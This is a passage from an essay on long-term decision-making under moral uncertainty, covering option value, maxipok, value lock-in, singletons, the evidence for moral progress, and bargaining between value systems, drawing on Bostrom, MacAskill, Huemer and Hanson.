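The choice in the worked example about values is all or nothing, so Epstein's exceptions don't affect it. But humanity will also have to decide how much to leave to later generations, which is a matter of degree. A generation that expected its descendants to be much wiser might reasonably leave them slightly less, because they would make better use of what they had.

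### Learning about values and learning about facts

A firm that waits a year will learn the price of its product even if it does no research. Nobody can count on gaining moral knowledge just by waiting, and people who think they have gained it may have no way to check.

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, under certain conditions, free evidence about facts can't lower a rational person's expected utility. London and Mohseni (2025) prove a similar theorem for values in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*. Under broad conditions, someone who pauses to work out more precisely what they value can expect to do better than someone who acts immediately.

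In one example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and both want it. At first they think they must either divide it or fight over it, and that any gain for one is a loss for the other. Then they realise that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind, so they can divide the orange in a way that is better for both.

Suppose the arborist values dividing the orange at 10. After reflection, the arborist distinguishes two ways of dividing it, one worth 16 and the other worth 4. Their average is still 10, but the arborist can now choose the one worth 16.

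The example about A and B may therefore understate the value of waiting, because it includes only two value systems. By reflecting, people might find a compromise that made the future worth 90 whichever system was right. Waiting to find it would be worth an extinction risk of up to 24%, even if nobody ever learned whether A or B was right.

London and Mohseni's theorem depends on a "reflection principle", by which the value a person now places on an option equals the value they expect, on average, to place on it after thinking more. People who expect propaganda to corrupt their values can't assume this. The theorem also covers only people who are working out their existing commitments in more detail, not people who come to care about something else entirely, as a civilisation might if it waited for centuries.

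Good's theorem has exceptions too, including one relevant to rival states, which is that learning can make a person worse off if others react to it. London and Mohseni show that clarifying values can still bring expected gains in extreme conflict, because it may turn a contest into an exchange, as it did for the arborist and the baker. But these gains are averages, and two states might instead discover that their values were even harder to reconcile than they had thought.

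### Can we compare what different moral theories say is at stake?

The calculations about A and B treat moral uncertainty just like uncertainty about facts. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) argue that this isn't always possible, and that the right way to decide depends on how much information the competing moral theories provide. A theory might only rank outcomes from best to worst, which leaves no numbers to average. Even if two theories both measure how much better one outcome is than another, they may have no common unit.

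In the worked example, the gap between success and failure is 80 whichever system is right. Suppose instead that the stakes are higher or lower if B is right, so that we have to multiply all the values in that case by some number before adding them to the values for A. If we are still 60% confident in A and certain to learn which system is right, the results are very different.

| Multiplier for B | Lock in A | Lock in B | Wait and learn | Highest risk worth accepting |
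|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 61 | 16 | 64 | 5% |
| 1 | 68 | 52 | 100 | 32% |
| 1.5 | 72 | 72 | 120 | 40% |
| 10 | 140 | 412 | 460 | 10% |

The multiplier can change which system to lock in, as well as how much risk is worth taking. If it is 10, people should lock in B even though they think A is more likely to be right. Waiting is most valuable when the two systems are evenly matched, because the answer is then most likely to make a large difference to the decision.

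We could avoid choosing a multiplier by giving every theory the same gap between its best and worst options, but then a theory on which the choice hardly matters would have as much influence as one on which almost everything is at stake. The example also assigns extinction a value of zero whichever system is right, though on some theories it would have a different value.

If we can agree on a scale, we can use the same method to value moral enquiry, an application MacAskill and colleagues discuss. In the original example, suppose there is a 10% risk of extinction during the wait and a 50% chance of learning the answer. Raising the chance of learning to 60% is then worth as much as reducing the risk of extinction from 10% to about 6.6%. Someone who cared only about survival would place no value on moral enquiry.

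It isn't obvious that everyone can be "60% confident" in a value system. For a moral realist this is a degree of belief, but people who think moral judgements express attitudes have to explain it differently. On James Lenman's account, which is close to Blackburn's, learning about values means learning what an improved version of yourself would approve of. *Moral Uncertainty* objects that you could know exactly what your improved self would approve of and still wonder whether it was right.

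### How far Bostrom relies on the option

Bostrom's second reason for maxipok is the "great option value" of being able to recognise value and change course towards it. He wants people to preserve this ability and ideally improve it, since they may not yet be able to even imagine the best outcomes.

In the condition he thinks humanity should aim for, people would have much greater intelligence, knowledge and judgement, a better ability to solve global coordination problems, far more technology and resources, and uncorrupted values. Coordination and technology would give them more options, better judgement would help them predict the results, and uncorrupted values would make them more likely to choose well. A singleton might provide the coordination, but one that froze its founders' values could prevent better judgement from having any effect.

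Bostrom doesn't think humanity can keep its options open by staying as it is. He compares humanity today to a rocket in mid-air. The rocket could burn less fuel and hover for a while, but it would eventually crash. To travel safely for a very long time, it needs to burn more fuel and reach space. Applied to the worked example, this means that waiting always carries some risk, and that the best way to wait may involve large and risky changes.

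Bostrom calls this way of thinking "complementary" to his main argument, which rests on the number of possible future lives. He doesn't calculate what the option is worth. He uses it to support maxipok rather than limit it, although mistakes smaller than an existential catastrophe can also destroy valuable options.

Bostrom closes part of the gap by counting moral uncertainty as a source of risk. He imagines an event that would reduce biodiversity and have no other important effects. If we aren't sure whether this would be bad, but are sure it wouldn't be good, we have reason to prevent it. Similarly, an outcome can count as an existential risk even if we know exactly what will happen, because it might be disastrous by the correct moral standard.

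Suppose a future worth 20 out of 100 counts as an existential catastrophe. Locking in A then carries a 40% existential risk, because A has a 40% chance of being wrong. If waiting were certain to reveal the right system, maxipok would favour waiting as long as the risk of extinction was below 40%. That threshold is too high, because waiting has the higher expected value only when the risk is below 32%. The two thresholds differ because maxipok treats a future worth 20 as if it were no better than extinction.

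If the wrong system would instead make the future worth 60, locking it in would probably not count as an existential catastrophe. Maxipok would then favour locking in A to avoid even a tiny risk of extinction, although waiting would be worth an extinction risk of up to 16%. In a footnote, Bostrom recommends continued philosophical deliberation and warns against "irrevocable mistakes in the meantime". That advice counts against locking in a mediocre system, even though maxipok would allow it.

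## When do keeping options open and maximising survival disagree?

People could aim to keep humanity's options open instead of maximising its chance of survival. Extinction would defeat both aims, because it closes every option. Many lesser disasters would also set back both, because a civilisation reduced to a few starving villages would have fewer choices and would be easier to wipe out. The aims conflict when people could make survival more likely by giving up the power to choose, for example by forming a singleton with fixed values.

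To follow a rule of keeping options open, people need a way to tell which of two situations leaves them more options. The obvious method is to count the options.

### Why counting options fails

The economists Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, looked for a way to rank menus of options by how much freedom they offer. They made three assumptions, each of which sounds reasonable:

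1. All menus with only one option offer the same freedom, since none of them offers a choice.
2. A menu with two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

Together, these assumptions imply that freedom depends only on the number of options. Four possible futures, a, b, c and d, show why. A menu with only a offers as much freedom as one with only c, so adding b to both means that {a, b} offers as much as {b, c}. Likewise, b alone offers as much as d alone, so adding c to both means that {b, c} offers as much as {c, d}. Therefore {a, b} and {c, d} offer equal freedom, even if a and b are wonderful while c and d are tyrannies. Adding a third tyranny to the second menu would make it offer more freedom than the first. Pattanaik and Xu themselves call this way of judging freedom "naive".

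In *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, Foster (2010) traces the problem mainly to the assumption that all one-option menus are equally free. If we keep that assumption and weaken the other two, the only ways left to rank menus are to count every option, count up to some limit, or treat all menus as equally free. The assumption makes sense if we know nothing about the options, but we know something about possible futures, and being stuck with a flourishing democracy is better than being stuck with a tyranny.

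Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, gives a better reason to want a longer menu. In his model, a person chooses a menu now and will pick one thing from it later. Some people would rather have two menus combined than either one separately, which seems odd if they will end up with only one thing. Kreps proved that, under certain conditions, such people behave as if they were uncertain about their own future tastes. A menu M is then worth

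V(M) = E[max u(x)]

where u(x) is how much the person will turn out to like option x, the maximum is over the options on the menu, and E is the average over the tastes they might have.

Suppose you are booking a restaurant and are equally likely to want fish or steak tonight. The dish you want will be worth 10 to you and the other 4. A restaurant that serves only one of them is worth 7 on average, and one that serves both is worth 10. If that restaurant also serves spoiled oysters, worth −20, it is still worth 10, because you will never order them. If you judged restaurants by counting their dishes, adding the oysters would seem as much of an improvement as adding the steak.

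The oysters are harmless only if you do the ordering. Foster points out that an extra option of below-average value makes the menu worse if chance picks from it, and that more options can only hurt you if a mortal enemy picks. A random choice between fish and steak is worth 7. Adding the oysters lowers that to −2, and an enemy's order is then worth −20.

Humanity doesn't fully control which of its possible futures it gets. If a new technology lets people choose between two good ways of living, they gain something even if they never switch. A weapon that lets a small group kill everyone also adds a possible future, but it's one that almost nobody would choose and that the group might impose on everyone else. Banning the weapon removes that option and makes all the others safer. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extends Kreps's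 model to people who sometimes prefer commitment to flexibility, as a dieter might prefer to have no cake in the house. A sensible rule about options would allow such restrictions and value only the good futures that people could bring about on purpose.

Even this version can't always rank two situations. Foster describes a cautious method that ranks one menu above another only if it is at least as good for every set of tastes the person might turn out to have. If those tastes are all similar, one excellent option may be enough, but if they vary widely, a good menu needs variety. This method can't rank a safe singleton against a dangerous open world, because people who would end up endorsing the singleton's values would be better off with the singleton, while people who would come to hate those values might prefer the open world despite its danger.

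### Irreversible losses on both sides

Another approach focuses on losses that nobody could undo. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed an "Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle" for environmental law in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). Under this principle, if a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should pay for the option of preventing it later. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), he describes this as paying a premium to freeze the status quo while new information comes in.

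Being cautious in this sense can require action. Sunstein contrasts "wait and learn" with "act, then learn", and thinks the second may be right for climate change. Cutting emissions early lets later generations avoid the worst damage if warming reaches the high end of the forecasts. Someone could defend an early world authority in the same way, by arguing that its drawbacks are worth accepting now so that there will be later generations to make choices.

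The principle needs a definition of irreversible harm, because a rule against doing anything irreversible would forbid everything. Sunstein (2008) admits in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that every loss is in one sense irreversible, since time runs in only one direction. If you play tennis this afternoon instead of working, you will never get those hours back. If a government delays drilling for oil in Alaska by five years, nobody will have that oil during those years.

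Sunstein thinks environmentalists have two narrower ideas in mind. One is the loss of flexibility, which economists measure with quasi-option value. The other is the loss of something distinctive, such as a species, that other goods can't simply replace. He argues that people misunderstand this second kind of loss if they treat it as equivalent to a sum of money, though he doesn't mean that a species is infinitely valuable. Human extinction would be irreversible in both senses, and the permanent disappearance of most of the world's cultures under a singleton might be too.

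The main difficulty, as Sunstein acknowledges, is that sometimes every option risks irreversible harm, and regulation itself may cause it. In an earlier article, Sunstein argued that trying to take precautions against every risk would be paralysing, because it would forbid "every imaginable step, including no step at all". A world government that froze its values would do irreversible harm, but so could keeping the status quo, if terrorists killed everyone because no government was strong enough to stop them.

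The Center for Progressive Reform, an American think tank, replies that critics of precaution often exaggerate this difficulty. For example, a country could avoid drilling many offshore oil wells by saving energy, which carries no appreciable risk. The reply works for some decisions about the long-term future. Waiting a few decades before letting anyone claim other star systems would probably sacrifice very little and might prevent a permanent mistake. The reply doesn't work for an early singleton, because both choices could lead to an enormous and permanent loss. People then have to estimate how large and how likely each loss is, and the principle doesn't provide those estimates.

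### Could later people put a bad future right?

One argument would mostly remove the conflict between survival and openness. Extinction is permanent, but if humanity survives, later people will know more than we do and can change course or even decide to end civilisation. Survival therefore seems worth securing even for someone who isn't sure the future will be good. On this view, people should concentrate on preventing extinction and leave everything else to their descendants.

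Winston Oswald-Drummond replies in *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* that people are least likely to have this option in the worst futures. Oswald-Drummond works at the Center for Reducing Suffering, which studies futures that contain suffering on a vast scale. The inhabitants of such a future probably couldn't reflect carefully and agree to end it, or wouldn't want to. If they were able and willing to, it is hard to see how things would have become so bad.

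Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose there is a 90% chance that humanity's future will be worth 100. There is a 5% chance that well-meaning people will make a mistake that leads to a future worth −200, and a 5% chance that a cruel ruler will create one worth −2,000. If nobody can ever stop a bad future, survival has an expected value of

0.9 × 100 − 0.05 × 200 − 0.05 × 2,000 = −20

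If later people could stop every bad future before it did any harm, the expected value would rise by 110, to 90. But if the well-meaning people would stop and the ruler wouldn't, it would rise by only 10, to −10, because nearly all the expected harm comes from the ruler.

Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, whom Oswald-Drummond quotes, make the same point about settling space. Future people would need fairly good and unselfish values to decide against it for moral reasons, and people with such values would probably settle space in a fairly good way anyway. Anthony DiGiovanni adds that people who settled space before thinking carefully about their values might be too far apart to coordinate a change of course.

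Lukas Gloor, another writer in the post, thinks the option still makes preventing extinction quite a bit more important, though not overwhelmingly so. Even a careful and compassionate civilisation would still have some risks of terrible outcomes to reduce, and it might discover something that changed how people thought about those risks. Oswald-Drummond recommends putting some effort into improving the future humanity will have if it survives, and doesn't suggest making extinction more likely.

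The value of an option also depends on who will hold it. One reader of the post observed that the argument works best for a person keeping their own options open, since humanity as a whole might choose the opposite of what that person would. The reader imagined machines that want to fill the universe with paperclips, but first pause for a long reflection on whether the paperclips should be green or blue.

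Oswald-Drummond's reply is also a warning against founding a singleton now in the hope of correcting its values later. Decent rulers might allow the correction, but those who most needed it would be the least likely to. The warning is less serious for futures that are only mediocre, because a society that mistreated animals but allowed free debate could still change its mind, as societies have before. And the reply doesn't count against every attempt to preserve options. Preventing a cruel ruler from gaining power, for example, preserves them in the cases where losing them would be worst.

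### Four rules applied to three cases

To compare the rules, suppose extinction is worth 0 and the best possible future is worth 100. If people freeze their present values, the future will be worth 60. If they survive with the choice still open, they have an even chance of finding better values and acting on them, which would make the future worth 100. Otherwise they end up with the present values, so an open future is worth 80 on average. They can choose between these arrangements:

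- A safe singleton with fixed values has a 1% risk of extinction, and otherwise leads to the future worth 60.
- A risky open world has a 30% risk of extinction, but if humanity survives, the choice is still open.
- A temporary authority has a 5% risk of extinction. There is a 75% chance that it will give up power once the danger has passed and leave the choice open, and a 20% chance that it will make itself permanent and become a tyranny worth 10.

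Each column of the table gives the score that one rule tells people to maximise.

| | Maximise survival (chance of surviving) | Maxipok (chance of avoiding existential catastrophe) | Keep options open (chance that people can still choose) | Expected value with learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe singleton with fixed values | 99% | 99% | 0% | 59.4 |
| Risky open world | 70% | 70% | 70% | 56 |
| Temporary authority | 95% | 75% | 75% | 62 |

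If the goal is to maximise survival, the singleton ranks first and the temporary authority a close second. The possible tyranny counts as a success by that standard because people would still be alive.

The singleton also does best under maxipok, since a future worth 60 falls well short of the best but isn't a drastic loss. The tyranny does count as an existential catastrophe, so the temporary authority is only slightly better than the open world. The singleton's high score depends on how large a loss must be to count as drastic. If the threshold is a loss of more than half, lowering the value of the singleton's future from 51 to 49 would cut its score from 99% to zero and move it from first place to last.

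Keeping options open means rejecting the singleton and choosing the temporary authority, which gives humanity the best chance of surviving with a choice still to make. A cruder version of the rule, never taking a step that might be irreversible, would mean choosing the risky open world. That would be a mistake here, because extinction in the open world is more likely than losing those options in any way under the authority. Even the better version goes wrong if the singleton's values are very good. Following it would mean giving up a singleton worth 99 for a 75% chance of being able to choose, although there would be almost nothing better to choose.

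Expected value with learning also favours the temporary authority, but only narrowly. The result depends on whether people would find better values and act on them. If they never did, an open future would be worth only 60, and the singleton would score 59.4, against 47 for the temporary authority and 42 for the open world. The temporary authority beats the singleton if the chance that people find and act on better values is above 41%, and the open world beats the singleton if that chance is above 62%. The rule about options would give the same scores in every case, because it does not measure what people do with their choices.

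The comparison also depends on the chance that the temporary authority becomes permanent. If this were above 24% instead of 20%, with the same risk of extinction, the singleton would have the higher expected value. Nobody could estimate the chance that precisely, and a formal time limit wouldn't guarantee that the authority ended. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a hypothetical dictator who secures power for only ten years, uses that time to find a way to hold on for another twenty, and then develops AGI in time to rule forever.

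The result also depends on how bad the tyranny would be. If it were worth −100, which is much worse than extinction, the temporary authority would have an expected value of 40, the lowest of the three. Maxipok treats all existential catastrophes as equally bad, so it would still rank the temporary authority above the open world. However, the example favours the open world by ignoring the chance that a tyrant might take over there too.

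### A replacement for maxipok

MacAskill and Assadi end *Beyond Existential Risk* by suggesting that the aim of minimising existential risk be replaced with a broader one, to "avoid negative lock-in events, and improve any lock-ins that do occur". They use "lock-in" for any state that civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to leave. Extinction is such a state, so the broader aim still includes preventing it. It also covers the permanent but moderate losses that maxipok permits.

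The advice to improve lock-ins is useful even when a lock-in is unavoidable. Suppose the safe singleton will be founded whatever anyone does. Removing its last 1% risk of extinction would add 0.6 to the expected value of the future, and improving its values so that the future was worth 61 instead of 60 would add 0.99. Under maxipok and the narrower survival-first rule, the better values would not count as an improvement. Under the rule about options, neither change would count, because people would have no choice either way.

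But the principle doesn't settle what to do when avoiding one bad lock-in makes another more likely. In Strong World Government, uniting locks in a 5% loss, while staying apart carries a 1% risk of extinction. Both are negative lock-ins, and MacAskill and Assadi choose between them by comparing expected values. They would also have to compare expected values to decide which lock-ins are negative. Freezing values for a future worth 60 is worse than a safe open future worth 80, but better than the risky open one, which is worth 56. Oswald-Drummond similarly replied to a reader that a lock-in that isn't good might still prevent a worse outcome.

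MacAskill and Assadi also propose that people work on "grand challenges", meaning events where the surrounding decisions could change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1%. In Strong World Government, the risk from bioterrorism is ten times this threshold and the damage from uniting is fifty times. Both problems therefore count as important, but the threshold can't be used to decide whether to unite. It is more useful for choosing what to work on. For example, the rights of digital minds and the ownership of space could easily be grand challenges, but someone who thought only about existential catastrophes might neglect them.

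In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill describes how people might apply both parts of the principle. Some of his proposals, such as delaying large-scale use of resources in space, seem to conflict little with survival. The sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country or company that captured much of it could turn a brief technological lead into permanent dominance without fighting a war.

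Other proposals for keeping values open could increase the risk of extinction. For instance, democracies could speed up their own AI development to stop autocracies from dominating the world after AGI, but MacAskill warns that some actions of this kind might worsen an international arms race.

Slowing AI development to keep options open could also endanger those options by creating a singleton. MacAskill wants to slow any "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, so that people have more time to make decisions that may be permanent. Rivals have an incentive to race ahead, so he suggests either giving one country or coalition a comfortable lead or putting AGI development under a single international project. He acknowledges a strong risk that this would create one extremely powerful entity and make autocracy more likely. He therefore prefers plans that divide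 power among several companies in the leading country or among the members of a democratic coalition, or plans that include the whole world.

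## Would later generations use an open future well?

In the comparison of a singleton, an open world and a temporary authority, people who failed to find better values kept the ones they had. But values can also get worse. If they do, even a perfectly safe open future might be worth less than one with locked-in values.

Suppose that freezing present values makes the future worth 60 out of 100. If people leave their values open, the future might improve to 100 or decline to 20. The possible gain and loss are both 40, so openness is better only if improvement is more likely than decline. Now suppose that present values would make the future worth only 10. Improvement to 100 would add 90 and decline to zero would lose 10, so freezing would be better only if decline were more than nine times as likely as improvement. But if decline led to a future worse than extinction, worth −100, the loss would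 be 110, and freezing would be better even if decline were only 85% as likely as improvement.

### Is the spread of liberal values evidence of moral truth?

The philosopher Michael Huemer (2016) argues in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* that values systematically tend to improve. His evidence is the spread of liberalism, by which he means treating people as moral equals, respecting individual dignity and opposing needless violence and coercion. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Every country has outlawed slavery. No country in 1800 was a democracy by modern standards, but about half were by the time Huemer wrote.

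Huemer concludes that these changes are not a random walk, because they fit together, have gone in the same direction for centuries, and have reached nearly every society. They were also too fast for biological evolution to explain. The United States abolished its segregation laws in the 1960s, for example, but not because racists had started having fewer children. Slavery may have ended because it suited farms better than factories, but that wouldn't explain why women won the vote or why governments gave up torture. If each change had a separate cause, it would be a coincidence that they all went in the same direction. Huemer thinks the simplest explanation is that liberal values are true and that people are slowly discovering this, just as societies with different creation myths came to agree about the age of the Earth.

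Huemer also explains how the discovery could happen. Most people absorb the values of their culture, but a few are slightly less biased and notice some of its mistakes. They rarely see the whole truth. John Locke, for example, argued for religious toleration but would not extend it to atheists. Reformers tend to argue better than their opponents and to have more influence, so society moves slightly towards them, and the next reformers start from there. Nobody has to be especially wise for this to work. If Huemer is right, freezing values would stop a process that reliably corrects mistakes.

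Other explanations don't involve moral truth. In a 2019 reply, Cofnas argues that many people adopt liberal values out of self-interest. He adds that prosperous societies suppress violence better and make it easier for people to empathise with one another. In *Testing Moral Progress*, Hanson also thinks rising wealth explains the trend better than moral learning does. A single cause like wealth could have changed many values at once, so the changes would not be a coincidence. Huemer points out that past aristocrats were rich and secure but not at all liberal. This counts against the idea that personal wealth makes people liberal, but living in a rich and peaceful society might still do so.

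In *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, Arvan (2021) accepts that Cofnas undermines Huemer's case for mind-independent moral facts, but thinks Cofnas's explanation supports another kind of moral realism. Moral progress might not need realism. In *Moral Teleology*, Sauer argues that cultural evolution can produce moral progress because institutions store improvements and pass them on.

The trend is also less uniform than Huemer suggests. He finds it hard to think of any issue on which attitudes have become less liberal, but the United States imprisons far more people than it used to. Liberal attitudes are also not the only measure of progress. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* considers how a total utilitarian, who wants as much wellbeing as possible, might judge the last two centuries. If American women had continued to have at least four children each on average, the country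 would now have more than a billion people, most of them living well. On this view, the move to small families may have been an enormous loss.

### Would slavery have ended anyway?

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill uses the abolition of slavery as his main example of a moral change that was far from inevitable. Slavery had existed in many societies for thousands of years, and the campaign that ended it grew out of activism by a small number of eighteenth-century Quakers. MacAskill argues that modern technology could have coexisted with widespread legal slavery. He draws on the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, who thinks the British campaign depended on unusual circumstances, including a crisis of national confidence during the American Revolution.

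Historians disagree about why Britain turned against slavery. In 1944, Eric Williams argued that the Caribbean plantations were in decline and that abolition suited Britain's new industrial economy. Seymour Drescher replied in 1977 that the slave economy was still growing when Britain banned the slave trade in 1807, so abolition went against the country's economic interests. In the 1830s, the government also paid slave owners £20 million in compensation, about 40% of its annual spending. Other historians give more credit to enslaved people, especially those who won the revolution in Haiti and those who rebelled in Jamaica in 1831.

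Even if Drescher is right that slavery was still profitable, abolition may not have been a fluke, because Huemer's reformers might have won the argument eventually. Huemer accepts that the American government freed slaves partly to help win a war, but thinks local accidents can't explain why every other country abolished slavery too. However, these countries didn't all decide independently. Forethought notes that many gave up slavery under British pressure, and that Germany and Japan embraced democracy after losing the Second World War. If a few powerful countries caused most of the changes, a hundred abolitions may be little better than a handful as evidence that abolition wasn't a fluke.

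Abolition was also reversible. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, and Napoleon restored it in 1802. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union forced millions of people into slave labour in the twentieth century.

If abolition was partly luck, the implications for a freeze depend on when it happens. A freeze in 1750 would have made slavery permanent, so even a small chance of abolition was worth keeping. By 1900, a freeze might have looked more attractive to people who feared that abolition would be reversed. But it would also have preserved colonial rule and, in most countries, permanently denied women the vote.

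### The conditions for moral progress

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell give a more conditional account than Huemer's. They ask when people will extend moral concern beyond their own group. They compare human morality to a water flea that grows spines and a helmet only if it detects the chemical traces of predators. The armour protects the flea, but it takes energy to grow and slows the animal down.

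Buchanan and Powell see hostility to strangers in a similar way. It protected early humans when other groups brought violence or disease or competed for scarce food, but it also made them miss opportunities to trade, marry and form alliances. So, they argue, humans evolved to adjust their morality to the level of threat they detect while growing up. They call inclusive morality a "luxury good", because it is likely to be widespread and stable only where people have overcome those harsh conditions. Safety alone does not guarantee it, because people also need cultural inventions, such as better moral arguments, and reasons to cooperate with strangers.

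Some of Buchanan and Powell's evidence comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money with a stranger. If the stranger rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Joseph Henrich and his colleagues found that people from societies with developed markets were much more likely to treat the stranger fairly. Buchanan and Powell think this is because markets let people see strangers as partners instead of enemies.

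On the same account, moral progress can reverse, because people will become more hostile to outsiders if the old dangers return, or if they merely believe they have. Buchanan and Powell describe a teachers' manual from Nazi Germany that told teachers to instil the Golden Rule, but to make clear that it applied only to "racial comrades". Nazi propaganda also exploited people's fear of infection by comparing Jews to rats and bacteria. A false belief that another group is hostile can become true, because people who act on it give the other group a reason to be afraid.

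Buchanan and Powell (2019) report in *Reply to Comments* that some critics have questioned whether greater inclusion is moral progress. Others say that a theory of moral progress first needs a theory of what is morally right. Buchanan and Powell's account also offers the least hope where people most need progress, since societies under serious threat are the least likely to become more inclusive.

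If Buchanan and Powell are right, survival and moral improvement are connected. The earlier comparison assumed that people had the same 50% chance of finding better values and acting on them in a dangerous open world as under a temporary authority. If constant danger reduced the open world's chance to 25%, its expected value would fall from 56 to 49. An authority that made people safer could therefore also make them better at moral reflection. But a ruler who wanted to keep emergency powers would have a reason to keep people frightened, which would make them worse at it.

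### Would people agree if they reflected for long enough?

Future people may have far more help with moral questions than anyone has had. Forethought imagines AI advisers that correct factual errors and faulty reasoning and simulate what each person would think after millions of years of reflection. Much disagreement today is about facts, so these advisers might narrow it. But MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse doubt that most people would converge on the right values and act on them.

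People today agree that health and wealth are good, partly because both are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values people getting what they want can both support a new hospital. With much better technology, the first might want to create minds that feel undifferentiated bliss and have hardly any desires, which the second might consider nearly worthless. Forethought compares moral reflection to two people walking from the same place in slightly different directions. They will still be close together after ten metres, but far apart after a hundred miles.

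If there are no objective moral facts, nothing obvious would make people's values converge again once they had diverged. Each person would have to make many choices, such as how much to trust their intuitions and how far to let an argument move them from their original beliefs. Even two people who became classical utilitarians would need to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. Shared human nature is unlikely to settle questions that precise.

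If there are moral facts, agreement is more likely, but people might not act on those facts. The correct morality could strike most people as alien. For example, you might still buy your partner a birthday present even if you suspect that countless years of ethical reflection would lead you to stop favouring your partner over a stranger. Like the immortal dictator in MacAskill and Assadi's example, people might avoid learning what morality requires, or learn it and not care. Politicians already choose advisers who share their outlook, and people may choose AI advisers in the same way.

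### Trade between value systems

Later generations may not need to agree on what is valuable to use an open future well. Forethought describes a future in which most people want a common-sense utopia and a minority are total utilitarians. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave all the other reachable galaxies to the minority. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted, because the majority would have little use for billions of extra galaxies. Similarly, if most people didn't care about digital minds but could treat them well at little cost, the few who cared could pay the majority to do so.

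Groups can also use the same resources to satisfy different values. If one values bliss and another values wisdom, they could create beings who are both blissful and wise. This works less well if each group wants as much as possible of something very specific. Two people who want to fill the universe with temples to different gods could gain less from a deal with each other than either could from a deal with an environmentalist, even though the two temple builders seem to have more similar values.

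The success of the right values would then depend on how much their supporters own before they start to trade. Forethought roughly guesses that altruists would be about ten times as common among people who always want more resources as in the whole population. If one person in a thousand were an altruist, altruists would make up about 1% of this group. They might also disagree about what is good, so the share that went to the right values could be smaller still.

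Threats could make the outcome much worse. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat a vast number of animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If he gives in, he has less to spend on doing good, and if he refuses, the animals may suffer. Morally better people may be less willing to make threats themselves, so they could lose most of their resources even if nobody carries out a threat.

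Carrying out only a few threats could still ruin the future if harm is cheaper to produce than good, or matters more. Suppose people spend 98% of all resources on good things and 2% on carrying out threats, and each unit spent on harm does 50 times as much harm as a unit spent on good does good. The value of the future is then

0.98 − 0.02 × 50 = −0.02

which is slightly worse than extinction. Forethought recommends trying hard to prevent such threats, even at some cost, but isn't sure that every group would accept a legal system that banned them, or that the system would last.

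A singleton could enforce such a ban and hold people to their agreements. But if only a few people held power, the right values would be less likely to have a supporter among those bargaining. A majority could also ban things that only a minority valued, even if leaving the minority alone would require almost no sacrifice.

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill thought that if humanity survived, the expected value of the future was less than 1% of what it could be. After considering convergence and trade, he raised his estimate to between 5% and 10%, so he still expected an open future to miss most of its potential value.

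### What competition selects for

Values can also change without anyone being persuaded. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom criticises the "Panglossian" view that evolution will keep producing better forms of life because it has done so in the past. Past success is weak evidence, since observers could only arise on a planet where evolution went well. Even if that success was no accident, conditions may change.

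He imagines people who have uploaded their minds to computers. They hire specialised programs to do arithmetic, then to write, and finally to make their personal decisions. Those who insist on doing everything themselves gradually lose out to more efficient competitors. The result could be a rich and complex economy with no conscious beings to enjoy it. In a milder version, the workers are conscious but do only repetitive work.

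Many human activities, such as dancing and telling jokes, seem to serve no practical purpose. Some biologists explain them as ways of showing off intelligence or health. Bostrom doubts that this function would preserve these activities, because uploaded minds could let an auditor inspect the minds directly, much as banks now judge a customer's finances by their accounts rather than their watch.

People who enjoy life could become a small minority even as their numbers grow. Suppose they make up 99% of the population and increase by 1% a year, while beings who only work make up the other 1% and increase by 2% a year. The two groups will be equal in size after about 466 years. After a thousand years, there will be far more people who enjoy life than at the start, but they will make up only about 0.5% of the population. Bostrom would still call this a disaster, because the workers would have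 taken resources that others could have used for something worthwhile.

If competition leads to this outcome, he thinks only a singleton could prevent it, but he doesn't recommend freezing society. Stopping undesirable kinds of mind from ever arising might require banning all experiments and social change, and he considers such a "fossilized world" undesirable in itself. He would prefer a singleton to rely on taxes and subsidies, permit new ways of living, and intervene later if any of them became dangerous. But it would have to keep believing that conscious, enjoyable lives are worth protecting.

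In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom claims only that nobody has good reason to be confident about where evolution will lead. He also leaves open whether people should support a singleton now, because a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

### Hanson on the danger of preventing change

Hanson worries more about the people who would control competition than about competition itself. In his blog post *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a reply to *What We Owe the Future*, he distinguishes two processes that he thinks MacAskill confuses. One is a takeover by an immortal power that imposes the same values forever. The other is competition among many groups, which may eventually make the fittest values the most common.

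Hanson considers the takeover unlikely. Firms, cities and nations can outlive any person, but their values often change, and software changes too, even though people can copy it perfectly. The institution that Finnveden and colleagues propose would partly address this by storing its original AI systems unchanged and consulting fresh copies. Hanson doubts that an AGI's values would be easy to separate from everything else it learns. He also doubts that any one AI system will improve fast enough to take over the world.

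MacAskill wants to protect moral progress from competition. His suggestions include international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous, and a long reflection before humanity takes irreversible steps. He accepts that people would have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Hanson replies that any power strong enough to enforce such rules could lock in values itself. He guesses that values would converge much faster under that power than under free competition. He also doubts that careful deliberation by experts has done much to change values in the past, so he expects less from a long reflection than MacAskill does.

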